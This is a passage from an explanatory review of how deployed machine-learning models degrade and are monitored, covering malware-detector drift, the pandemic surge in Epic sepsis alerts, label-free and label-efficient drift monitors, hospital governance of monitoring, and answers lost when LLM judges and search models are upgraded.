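Researchers have not established how much of this ageing attackers cause on purpose. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists three ways in which malware changes. Malware authors fix bugs and add abilities, the software they use to build it changes, and they use encryption and other tricks to avoid detection. All three can alter the same features, and a dataset records when an app appeared but not why its author changed it.

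Natural changes in malware alone can weaken a detector considerably. In the data used for *TIF* (2025), a malware family called Dowgin was common in the training period and then gradually disappeared, while another, Artemis, emerged. This population shift would hurt a detector even if no malware author had ever tried to evade one. But the study excluded attacks designed around a particular detector, so it does not show whether natural change or deliberate evasion does more damage.

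The results of Haque and colleagues suggest that changes in malware matter more than changes in ordinary apps. False alarms fell, whereas they would have risen if ordinary apps had come to look malicious. This doesn't show that malware authors meant to evade detection, because new families can look unfamiliar without being designed to hide. Angioni and colleagues infer such intent from the spread of harmless-looking features and the decline of suspicious ones. But several features on their list come from advertising services such as RevMob and AdMob, so malware authors may simply have changed how they earned money. Intent can be clearer in individual cases. For example, Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, a malicious Android program that scrambles its manifest to avoid analysis.

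Some apparent ageing may also come from how researchers collect apps. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found that detectors performed very differently on two widely used datasets covering the same period.

### Renamed functions and opponents who react

Whether a change is natural or deliberate affects which remedy can work. Suppose a new version of Android renames the function that reports the phone's Wi-Fi connection. The detector trained by Angioni and colleagues adds 0.15 to an app's score for the old name and has no weight for the new one, so a malicious app that uses the new name scores 0.15 less. A compatibility layer that records the new name under the old one restores the 0.15 without retraining. This works because the list of renamed functions is the same for every app, and nobody changes it in response to the layer.

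The APIGraph feature set goes further by grouping functions that do similar things, much as the Boston researchers grouped fields into clinical concepts. In Alam and colleagues' tests, a detector that was never retrained had an F1 of 0.665 with APIGraph's 1,159 features and 0.449 with 16,978 Drebin features. The two tests used apps from different years, so grouping may explain only part of the gap.

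Neither approach stops a malware author from adding Google's address to an app. The app does contain the address, so the record is correct and there is nothing to translate. An engineer could make the layer ignore the address, but harmless apps that contain it would then look more suspicious, and the malware author could add a Facebook address instead. The author can also replace a suspicious function with one from a different group, and can see what the layer does before choosing the next change.

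Retraining can make a detector rely less on Google's address as a sign that an app is harmless, but it also gives malware writers a new set of weights to work around. Tests on old malware capture only part of this contest, because the people who wrote malware between 2015 and 2018 were trying to escape the detectors of the time and could not react to the copies of Drebin that researchers later trained. A widely used detector might therefore age faster than *TESSERACT*'s results suggest. Similarly, recent work on language models has found that defences that pass tests using only fixed attacks often fail once attackers adapt.

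## A hospital sepsis alarm in the pandemic, and monitoring without labels

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused a computer alarm for sepsis because nurses reported that it was going off too often. The alarm came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis from their electronic records. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model.

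Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the nurses' reports with alert counts from four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the counts by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| All 24 hospitals, daily figures | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
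|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, which rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

That share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer of their healthier patients. If none of the missing 3,525 patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have equalled 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, took another 410 alerts a day, which could have come from patients who were sicker than usual or from the model misclassifying COVID-19 as sepsis.

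We can't tell which it was from the number of alerts. For example, if 200 of the 953 earlier alerts were correct (21%), the share could have risen to 26%, with 350 of the 1,363 later alerts correct, or fallen to 15%, with only 200 correct. The count also leaves out patients with sepsis whom the model missed. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that hospitals had designed many of their responses for bacterial sepsis, so these responses may not suit COVID-19 patients. Pausing the alerts may therefore have been sensible even if the model was as accurate as before.

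The sepsis model was not very accurate to begin with, at least in some hospitals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic centre in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Because accuracy varied so much between hospitals, a hospital could not tell how much accuracy the model had lost in the pandemic unless it had measured the model's accuracy there beforehand.

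In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) puts its AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The share of alerts that are correct is still low, and staff still receive many of them.

### Watching the inputs

Measuring a model's accuracy requires the correct answers, called labels, which often arrive late. A bank may learn of a fraud only when the customer disputes the charge, and of a loan default months after lending the money. In a hospital, treatment can also change the label. If a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics prevent sepsis, the record will show a false alarm.

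Many teams therefore monitor the model's inputs, which are available immediately. Others monitor very little. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

One simple input test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single measurement. For every value $x$, it takes the share of old readings at or below $x$, written $F_{\text{old}}(x)$, and the same share of new readings, $F_{\text{new}}(x)$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

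$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{old}}(x)|$$

If $D$ is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the ward with the 38.0 °C fever rule starts taking temperatures in the early morning, when healthy people are slightly cooler. Last month, 500 of its 1,000 patients had readings of 36.8 °C or less, and this month 600 of 1,000 do, so $D$ is at least 0.10. With samples of this size, a gap above about 0.06 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. But if no reading has crossed 38.0 °C, the rule flags the same patients as before and its error rate is still 0.065. The monitor has correctly detected a change in the inputs, but it is a false alarm about the rule's accuracy.

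The result also depends on the number of patients. With 100 patients a month, the gap would have to exceed about 0.19, and the test would probably miss this change. With 100,000, a gap of 0.006 would be enough, so a large hospital system could get alarms about differences too small to matter. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found the same dependence on sample size in tests that included the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It also found that a model's performance did not reliably indicate whether the images had changed.

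Testing each input separately produces more false alarms as the number of inputs grows. A team that tests 100 inputs every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect about five false alarms a week even if nothing changes. Other tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare many inputs at once, but they can need large samples to detect a change in only a few of them.

Some input alarms do point to real problems. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) describes a monitor that used no labels and detected changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Updating the model in response to the monitor's alarms improved predictions during the pandemic. Dolin and colleagues recommend following an input alarm with a second test of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the hospital sets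 in advance. That test needs labels, or a way to estimate performance without them.

### Two explanations for the same drop in activity

Estimating a model's performance from its inputs requires an assumption about why the inputs changed. Leest and colleagues show how much this assumption matters with their model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. The model scores each subscription a week before it expires, and the service waits until 30 days after expiry to see whether the customer renews, so each label arrives 37 days after the prediction.

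Suppose recorded listening falls. Subscribers may really be listening less, a population shift that makes them more likely to leave. Or the database may have failed to join some subscribers to their listening records and filled in zeros, a recording shift that doesn't affect whether they leave. The recorded activity can look the same either way.

In an invented example, a model predicts that active subscribers will stay and inactive ones will leave. In an earlier month with known outcomes, 800 of 1,000 subscribers were active and 200 were inactive. Five percent of the active ones left, and half of the inactive ones did. The model was therefore wrong about 40 active and 100 inactive subscribers, an error rate of 14%. This month, the database lists 600 subscribers as active and 400 as inactive, and nobody knows yet who will leave.

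Importance weighting treats the drop as real. It keeps the old cases and their labels but counts each case more or less heavily, to match the new mix. A case with recorded input $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Each active subscriber in the old data counts as 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 of a person, and each inactive one as 0.4/0.2 = 2. The 40 errors on active subscribers become 30 and the 100 errors on inactive ones become 200, for an estimated error rate of 23%. The estimate is correct if people with the same recorded activity leave at the same rate as before.

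Optimal transport treats the drop as a recording fault. It pairs each new record with an old one, keeping the total difference within pairs as small as possible, and gives the new record the old one's label. Here, only 200 of the old subscribers were inactive, so 200 of those now listed as inactive must be paired with old active subscribers. The method therefore labels 95% of these 200 as staying, while the model predicts that they will all leave, which counts as 190 errors. With 30 errors on the active subscribers and 100 on the other inactive ones, the estimated error is 32%.

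| Cause of the drop | True error | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 23% | 23% | 32% |
| The join failed | 32% | 23% | 32% |

Leest and colleagues found the same pattern with real subscription data. They imitated a change in behaviour by drawing more subscribers with low activity, and a failed join by setting the activity of a random half of subscribers to zero. They then estimated the model's F1 score with each method and compared the estimates with the true score. The table gives the average absolute error over 30 runs.

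| Cause of the drop | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the cause it assumes and did worse than making no adjustment when the other cause was present. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave the best estimate, possibly because the two causes' effects on F1 partly cancelled out.

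Leest and colleagues propose using records kept by the data pipeline. Many pipelines can log whether a join succeeded for each subscriber. If 30% of joins failed, an engineer can erase the same share of activity data from the old, labelled cases and run the model on them. Importance weighting then adjusts for real changes in the population, using only inputs that the fault did not affect, such as the subscriber's age. In the subscription tests with missing data, the combined estimate of F1 was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting alone, 15.7 for optimal transport and 11.2 for assuming no change.

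An average error of almost 7 points is still large, and in these tests the researchers gave the method information about which faults had occurred. In the twelve-week trial, the method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled from the week before. The drop occurred even without the faults the researchers had added, and they did not establish its cause. For checking only whether a join has failed, the log is better evidence than any comparison of activity levels.

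### Disagreement among models that fit the old data

Another approach is to look for inputs for which the old data did not determine the right answer. Suppose the old ward had no patients with temperatures between 37.6 and 38.4 °C. Rules with thresholds of 37.7, 38.0 and 38.3 would then fit the old data equally well. If many of the new patients have temperatures of 37.9 or 38.1, the three rules will give different answers for them, so the hospital has reason to doubt whichever rule it uses.

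In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a three-stage monitor called D3M.

In training, the network learns a range of plausible values for its last layer instead of one fixed set. The deployed model makes its predictions by averaging over this range, and random draws from the range give alternative predictions.

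For calibration, the software takes a random batch of $m$ old cases that it did not use in training. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and records how often each differs from the deployed model. If $\bar{y}_i$ is the deployed model's answer for case $i$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is the answer in draw $k$, the highest disagreement rate is

$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\right]$$

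Repeating this with 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

After deployment, the software computes $\phi$ for each batch of $m$ new cases and raises an alarm if $\phi$ exceeds, for example, 90% of the values from calibration. It needs neither labels nor the original training data, which helps when privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping old records with the model.

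If the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, about 10% of batches will set off an alarm at this setting. Nguyen and colleagues also prove a limit for some kinds of shift, though for an idealised version of D3M that searches every model that fits the old data well and chooses between two classes. If none of those models disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most

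$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,O\left(e^{-n\varepsilon_0^2 + d}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate (here 10%), $n$ is the number of training cases, $d$ measures how flexible the type of model is, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a small safety margin. The second term is negligible only when $n\varepsilon_0^2$ is much larger than $d$. That is realistic for simple models, but large neural networks are so flexible that the limit may say little about them.

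This guarantee is limited because a shift can increase disagreement without reducing accuracy. If the new patients all have temperatures of 38.1 °C and are all infected, the 38.0 rule is right about every one of them, even though the 38.3 rule disagrees. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a rise in disagreement proves a rise in error if it is at least $2(\kappa + \varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the distance between the old and new input distributions and $\varepsilon$ is the model's original error. But by the definition of that distance, disagreement cannot rise by more than $\kappa$, so no real shift can meet this condition. The proof in the other direction is sound. If the correct answer for each input stays the same and the type of model could in principle represent it, a real loss of accuracy means that at least one model that fits the old data disagrees more on the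 new data.

D3M can still miss such a loss because it compares only the highest disagreement rates. If some alternative model already disagreed with the deployed model on the old data as much as any alternative does on the new data, the chance of an alarm stays close to the false-alarm rate, no matter how many cases arrive. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, newly collected photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

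| New cases in the batch | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

An earlier monitor called Detectron caught 82% of the shifts in heart patients and 83% of those in photographs using 50 cases, but it requires keeping the training data and training new models during deployment.

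These rates somewhat overstate how well D3M would work in a hospital. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the shifts used in the test, which a hospital could not do for a shift that has not happened yet. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on old data, and discarded the runs that missed this threshold. A hospital could apply the same check before switching on the monitor, and would need to, because some runs failed it.

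In a more realistic test, they trained a model on records from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. Its accuracy barely fell over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the tests it was compared with. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with increasing numbers of patients over 85. Accuracy fell clearly, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the drop. This second shift was extreme (about 0.8% of the younger group died, compared with 7.8% of the older one), so the low number of alarms in the first test is the more useful result for a hospital.

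### A few true labels and many predicted ones

Hospitals and companies can usually get some labels if they pay for them, for example by having a doctor review a few patient charts each day. But checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a team tests each month whether its model has got worse, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. With daily tests, it is over 99% after 100 days.

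A sequential test controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. As data arrive, it calculates a lower limit $L_t$ on the model's average error since monitoring began. An ordinary 95% limit has a 5% chance of being wrong each time someone calculates it. A sequential test uses a wider margin to keep the chance that $L_t$ is ever wrong below a fixed value. The team can therefore check the limit as often as it likes and stop when the limit crosses the alarm threshold, although the wider margin makes the alarm slower.

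Such a test needs many labels, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number by adding predicted ones. A second model, which can be larger than the deployed one, labels cases that no person has checked. Its mistakes would bias the result, so the method uses the few true labels to measure and remove the bias. The estimated error at each step is

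$$\hat{R}_t = \eta\,A_t + (B_t - \eta\,C_t)$$

where $A_t$ is the deployed model's error on the unchecked cases according to the predicted labels, $B_t$ is its error on the checked cases according to the true labels, and $C_t$ is its error on those same checked cases according to the predicted labels. The number $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose the deployed model's error, measured against the predicted labels, is 12% on 1,500 unchecked cases and 10% on 100 checked cases. Measured against the true labels, its error on the checked cases is 18%. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated error is 12% + 18% − 10% = 20%. A poor second model doesn't bias this estimate, because its mistakes affect $A_t$ and $C_t$ equally on average. But it can make the estimate noisier and delay the alarm, so the software adjusts $\eta$ using data from earlier steps.

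The monitor raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $U_0$ is an upper limit on the model's original error and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the team will tolerate. If the average error never exceeds the original error by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$, which the team chooses. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept change, and however bad the second model is. It does require each step's checked cases to be a random sample of the cases arriving then. A hospital that reviewed only the charts of patients with alerts would not meet this requirement, and its estimate would leave out the patients whom the model missed.

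Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier as they gradually added noise to the pictures, and on a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases.

| Task | Average error passes the tolerated level | Alarm with true and predicted labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
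| Questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

Predicted labels shortened the delay before the alarm by about a fifth on the image task and an eighth on the question task. A better second model shortened it more. When GPT-4.1 labelled the questions, the alarm came at about step 450. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm on the image task. In repeated trials without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below the target.

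The gains are modest, and the researchers allowed a fairly high chance of a false alarm ($\delta$ = 25%). A stricter setting would have taken longer to raise the alarm. Much of the remaining delay comes from averaging the error since the start. If a model's error is 10% for 400 steps and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 134 steps to exceed 15%, even if every label is known. A team that needs to catch sudden failures would have to restart the average periodically or use a different test, and each restart would use up some of the permitted chance of a false alarm.

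### A change that leaves the inputs alone

Without true labels, even a perfect monitor of the inputs can miss a large change in how they relate to the outcome. The earlier fever rule flagged 125 of 1,000 patients, 80 of them infected, and missed 20 other infections. Suppose a harmless virus starts to cause most of the fevers, while a new strain of the infection usually causes none. The ward's temperatures are distributed exactly as before, but the infection is now present in only 20 of the 125 patients with a fever and in 80 of the 875 without one. The rule therefore makes 105 false alarms and misses 80 infections, and its error rises from 0.065 to 0.185.

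In this case, $P(Y \mid X^*)$ has changed and $P(X^*)$ has not. A monitor without labels receives only the inputs and what the frozen model computes from them, and these have the same distribution before and after the change. Any such monitor, however well designed, is therefore as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it. If it raises an alarm on 5% of the days when nothing is wrong, it will also do so on 5% of the days after the change.

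The methods above fail in the way this argument predicts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no difference beyond chance. Importance weighting gives every old case a weight of 1 and estimates the error at 0.065. The alternative models in D3M disagree as often as they did during calibration. Each method assumes in some form that the relationship between inputs and answers has not changed, and testing that assumption requires the missing labels.

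Many concept changes also alter the inputs slightly, which an input monitor may detect. People can also learn of a change from outside the data, for example from a public health notice about the new strain. But the dependable way to detect a concept change is to collect some labels whether or not an input monitor has raised an alarm. If doctors tested 100 randomly chosen patients, they would expect the rule to be wrong about six or seven of them before the change and about 18 or 19 after it, a difference that a small sample can reveal. Dolin and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure that includes a separate test for concept change using labels. A hospital that left out this test and collected outcomes only after an input alarm could miss a concept change that didn't trigger the alarm.

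Sepsis is also hard to label because doctors define it in more than one way. Epic trained the second version of its model on a definition called Sepsis-3, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) evaluates that version against several definitions. If a hospital changed its definition, the model's measured accuracy would change too, much as the switch to ICD-10 altered outcomes taken from diagnosis codes.

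### Who responds to an alarm

At Michigan, nurses noticed the problem and the university had the means to pause the alerts within weeks. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) found that such arrangements are not standard. They interviewed 21 people who work on AI in healthcare, including clinicians, computer scientists and legal experts. Almost all of them knew that models can get worse over time, but none described a well-funded, structured system for checking. The chief medical informatics officer of one large medical centre recalled that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had begun with a yearly check.

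Some failures were discovered by accident. A computer scientist described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Although the system was not an AI system, a model that used its results would have received faulty inputs throughout that time.

A team that does monitor its models can detect more change than it can usefully investigate. One interviewee's team checks whether its predictions are drifting, and they always are. The predictions differ between Mondays and Fridays and between seasons, and they shift whenever the hospital changes its policies. The team sets thresholds to filter out the routine variation, since an alarm that is always on gives no information. When a measure crosses a threshold, the team tries retraining the model or looks for better inputs. Deciding how much change is worth investigating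 takes knowledge of both the model and the hospital.

The interviewees did not agree on who that person should be. A machine-learning researcher said that checking a deployed model was not a researcher's role and suggested the hospital's IT department, but added that IT staff were already overwhelmed by old software. Clinicians see the results, but each sees only a few. Two nurses may notice, months apart, that a tool worked badly for a patient, without either learning that it is a pattern. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch every error with sending a whole football team off the field except the goalkeeper. Junior engineers learn to maintain the models, one informatician said, but then leave for better-paid jobs and take what they know with them.

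Owens and colleagues think the neglect is partly strategic, because a hospital may avoid liability for harm that it never detected. Their interviews support a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that hospitals feel pressure to adopt AI quickly and fear being left behind, while maintenance earns little recognition. Neither explanation rests on a broad sample, since the researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts and every interviewee did some academic research. Smaller hospitals may be worse off because they have fewer specialists. One interviewee worried that a model watched closely at a large academic centre could fail unnoticed at a community hospital in southern Idaho.

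Several interviewees suggested borrowing rules from other fields. One wanted something like a car's service manual, with a check of the data and the model's performance every three months. Another pointed to hospital laboratories, which must test a method locally even if federal regulators have approved it. Under American law, each certified laboratory also has a named director, who can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact for inspectors. That interviewee and some colleagues were trying to persuade others to adopt the same arrangement for AI.

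## Retraining and upgrades that fix some answers and break others

When a monitor raises an alarm or a supplier releases a stronger model, a team has to decide whether to replace its current model. Most teams check whether the new model gets more answers right overall. A new model can pass that check and still fail on many cases the old one handled correctly.

Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its successor answers 850. The successor corrects 110 of the old model's 200 mistakes, but it misses 60 of the 800 questions that the old model got right. Each of those 60 is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of formerly correct answers that the update loses:

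$$\mathrm{NFR} = P(\text{new wrong} \mid \text{old right}) = \frac{60}{800} = 7.5\%$$

Accuracy rises by 5 points, just as it would have if the successor had corrected 50 mistakes and introduced no new ones. You can't tell the two updates apart from accuracy alone.

The 60 lost answers can do disproportionate harm because people have adapted to the old model. Suppose staff know which kinds of question it gets wrong and check all 200 by hand, so no mistake reaches a customer. After the upgrade, they keep checking the same 200 questions. The 110 corrections save them no work until someone notices, while the 60 new mistakes go straight to customers. In practice, staff never know a model's weaknesses this exactly, but they learn roughly where to trust it. Programmers also adapt software to the old model by tuning prompts to its behavior and setting thresholds on its scores.

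### A judge of search results and its successor

Human graders are expensive, so many search engine developers now have a language model grade how well each result answers a query. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested what happens when a newer model replaces an older one and the prompt stays the same. They used queries and passages from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems, for which people had graded each passage from 0 to 3. A model's judgement counted as correct only if it matched the human grade exactly. The models came from six families: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama.

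With one prompt, UMBRELA, the judge grades the passage directly. The other, EXAM, uses a rubric. A model writes exam questions for each query, and the judge rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each one. These ratings determine the grade. The exam questions stayed the same for all versions within a family, so only the judge changed.

The table shows some of the losses, and its last column gives them as approximate negative flip rates. Yu and colleagues describe their rates as shares of formerly correct judgements, but the rates fit their accuracy figures only if they are shares of all judgements.

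| Update | Prompt | Overall accuracy | Lost, share of all judgements | Lost, share of formerly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct | fell | 28.0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Rubric | rose | 11.5% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Direct | fell | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Direct | rose | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Direct | rose | 4.8% | 11% |
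| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Rubric | rose | 11.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Direct | barely changed | 2.3% | 5% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of the judgements its predecessor had got right. The smallest loss of correct judgements came from a minor update between two Gemini versions released within months of each other. But the size of an update only roughly predicts the loss, since the much larger update from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 caused a smaller loss than the update from Llama 3 to 3.1.

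The rubric more than doubled the losses in one family and more than halved them in another. Yu and colleagues suggest that a slight change in the model can change its result on one step of the rubric, and so the final grade, whereas after a major change the rubric's explicit questions keep the model closer to its old behaviour. They did not test this explanation.

GPT-5 Mini remained a much better judge than its flip rate suggests. On the 2020 data, its exact agreement with people fell from 60.3% to 38.7%, but the correlation between its grades and theirs barely moved, from 0.550 to 0.544. It seems to have ranked the passages about as well as before but used the grades differently. A developer who only needs to rank the passages might hardly notice the change, but one who counts the passages graded 3 could get a very different total.

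To find the causes of the regressions, the researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the written reasoning of old and new versions in the Gemini Flash family. With the direct prompt, it attributed 31% of the regressions to too much attention to one keyword or detail. With the rubric, it attributed 33% to the new version treating a marginally relevant passage as irrelevant, and another 18% to the new version giving a grade that contradicted its own reasoning. These diagnoses are tentative because Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under examination and people checked only 50 of its verdicts.

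Some of the smaller losses may also be noise. When the researchers ran each Gemini Flash version three times, its accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, but individual judgements can change between runs and cancel out in the total.

### Predicting which answers will be lost

If software could detect likely flips, it could send those cases to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of these flips in five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The open-weight models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote short programs.

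Flips were common even when accuracy rose. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro rose by 2.1 points, but the new model got 365 of the old one's 1,245 correct answers wrong, or 29%. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the same update lost only 2.6% of the old model's correct answers. Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without reasoning first and Qwen 2.5 got fewer than half of the questions right. Consistent with this, flips on MMLU-Pro were concentrated among answers the old model had little confidence in. On programming tasks, the old model's confidence was much less useful for predicting flips.

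Sheng and Lu tested signals from a single model, such as its confidence, and signals that compare the two versions. One comparison, likelihood drift, measures how much more probability one version assigns to a given answer than the other does. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparisons between versions helped more often, but the best signal depended on the update, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

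The predictions also got worse under realistic conditions. When Sheng and Lu looked only at MMLU-Pro questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. A company doesn't know which questions those are. Across all questions, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.63, because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong, which aren't flips.

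Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. On one set of programming problems, this recovered 29% of the flips after an update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. On another set, after an update from Llama 3 to 3.1, it recovered 31% of the flips but left accuracy unchanged, because the old model got some answers wrong that the new one had got right. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so a company choosing them in advance might do worse. The comparisons also require running both versions and reading their internal probabilities, which suppliers of closed models generally don't expose.

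### Keeping old successes through an upgrade

The outputs of old and new systems are easier to combine when they are ranked lists. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a long-established search method that matches words, with three neural search models. Each replacement found a relevant passage for more queries overall. But when only the top result counted, the replacements failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the queries that BM25 had handled correctly, depending on the model and the collection. When the top ten results counted, they failed on 1.9% to 12.4%. These figures may overstate the harm, because useful passages counted as failures if nobody had labelled them as relevant.

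One way to merge the old and new systems' lists is to score each passage $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ for each list it appears in and add the scores. A passage that both systems rank fifth scores 2/65, or about 0.031, and beats a passage that the new system ranks first and the old one doesn't list, which scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The merged list therefore keeps many old successes but can push out the best passages that only the new system finds. On a collection of questions about Wikipedia, merging cut the number of queries lost to one replacement from 97 to 23, but it also cut the number of newly served queries from 1,274 to 896. Merging thus saved 74 old successes and lost 378 new ones, which is worthwhile only if an old success matters about five times as much as a new one. On another collection, alternating between the two lists reduced the losses and served more queries overall.

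Developers who control the model's parameters have other options. Sheng and Lu cite work on training an adapter, a small add-on that makes a new version more compatible with the old one. Irankhah and Arif cite a method that averages the parameters of the two versions to reduce flips while keeping the gains. Customers of a closed model can do neither, but if they have pinned the old version, they can at least compare the two versions on their own cases before switching.

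### The decision as a calculation

Retraining carries the same risk of breaking old answers as an upgrade, along with the cost of the work, so a team needs some way to decide when it is worth doing. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reduces the decision to a comparison of costs. Let $C$ be the cost of retraining, $B$ the cost of leaving a stale model in place if the world has changed, and $p$ the probability that it has. Retraining costs $C$ whether or not anything has changed. Leaving the model alone costs $B$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, or $pB$ on average. The team should therefore retrain when

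$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

Katz gives the example of a forecasting model that costs about \$1,000 to retrain, including four hours of an engineer's time at \$150 an hour and an allowance for the risk that the new version breaks something. Stale forecasts cost \$500 a day. If the team would otherwise leave the model in place for ten days, the loss from stale forecasts, $B$, is \$5,000, and the threshold for retraining is a 20% probability of change. At a 30% probability, leaving the model alone costs \$1,500 on average, so retraining is cheaper. At 10%, it costs \$500, so the team should wait.

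The cost of negative flips belongs in $C$. Katz's figures include about \$400 for regressions. If the flips would cost \$1,200 to find and fix, $C$ rises to \$1,800 and the threshold to 36%. The rule assumes that retraining removes the whole loss, so $B$ should include only the part that retraining can recover. If $C$ stayed at the original \$1,000 and retraining recovered half of the loss, the threshold would be 40%. Yearly retraining on the Boston hospital's raw record fields recovered little at first, which would have made the threshold even higher.

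The probability $p$ is harder to estimate than the costs. Katz suggests raising it around known events, such as a price change, and regularly training a small "shadow" model on recent data. If the shadow model clearly beats the deployed one, the world has probably changed. If both do badly, the fault may lie in the data pipeline. Katz offers these as design advice and doesn't test them on real data. The rule does little to help an organisation that can't estimate what a stale model costs it.

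### Forecasting a whole schedule

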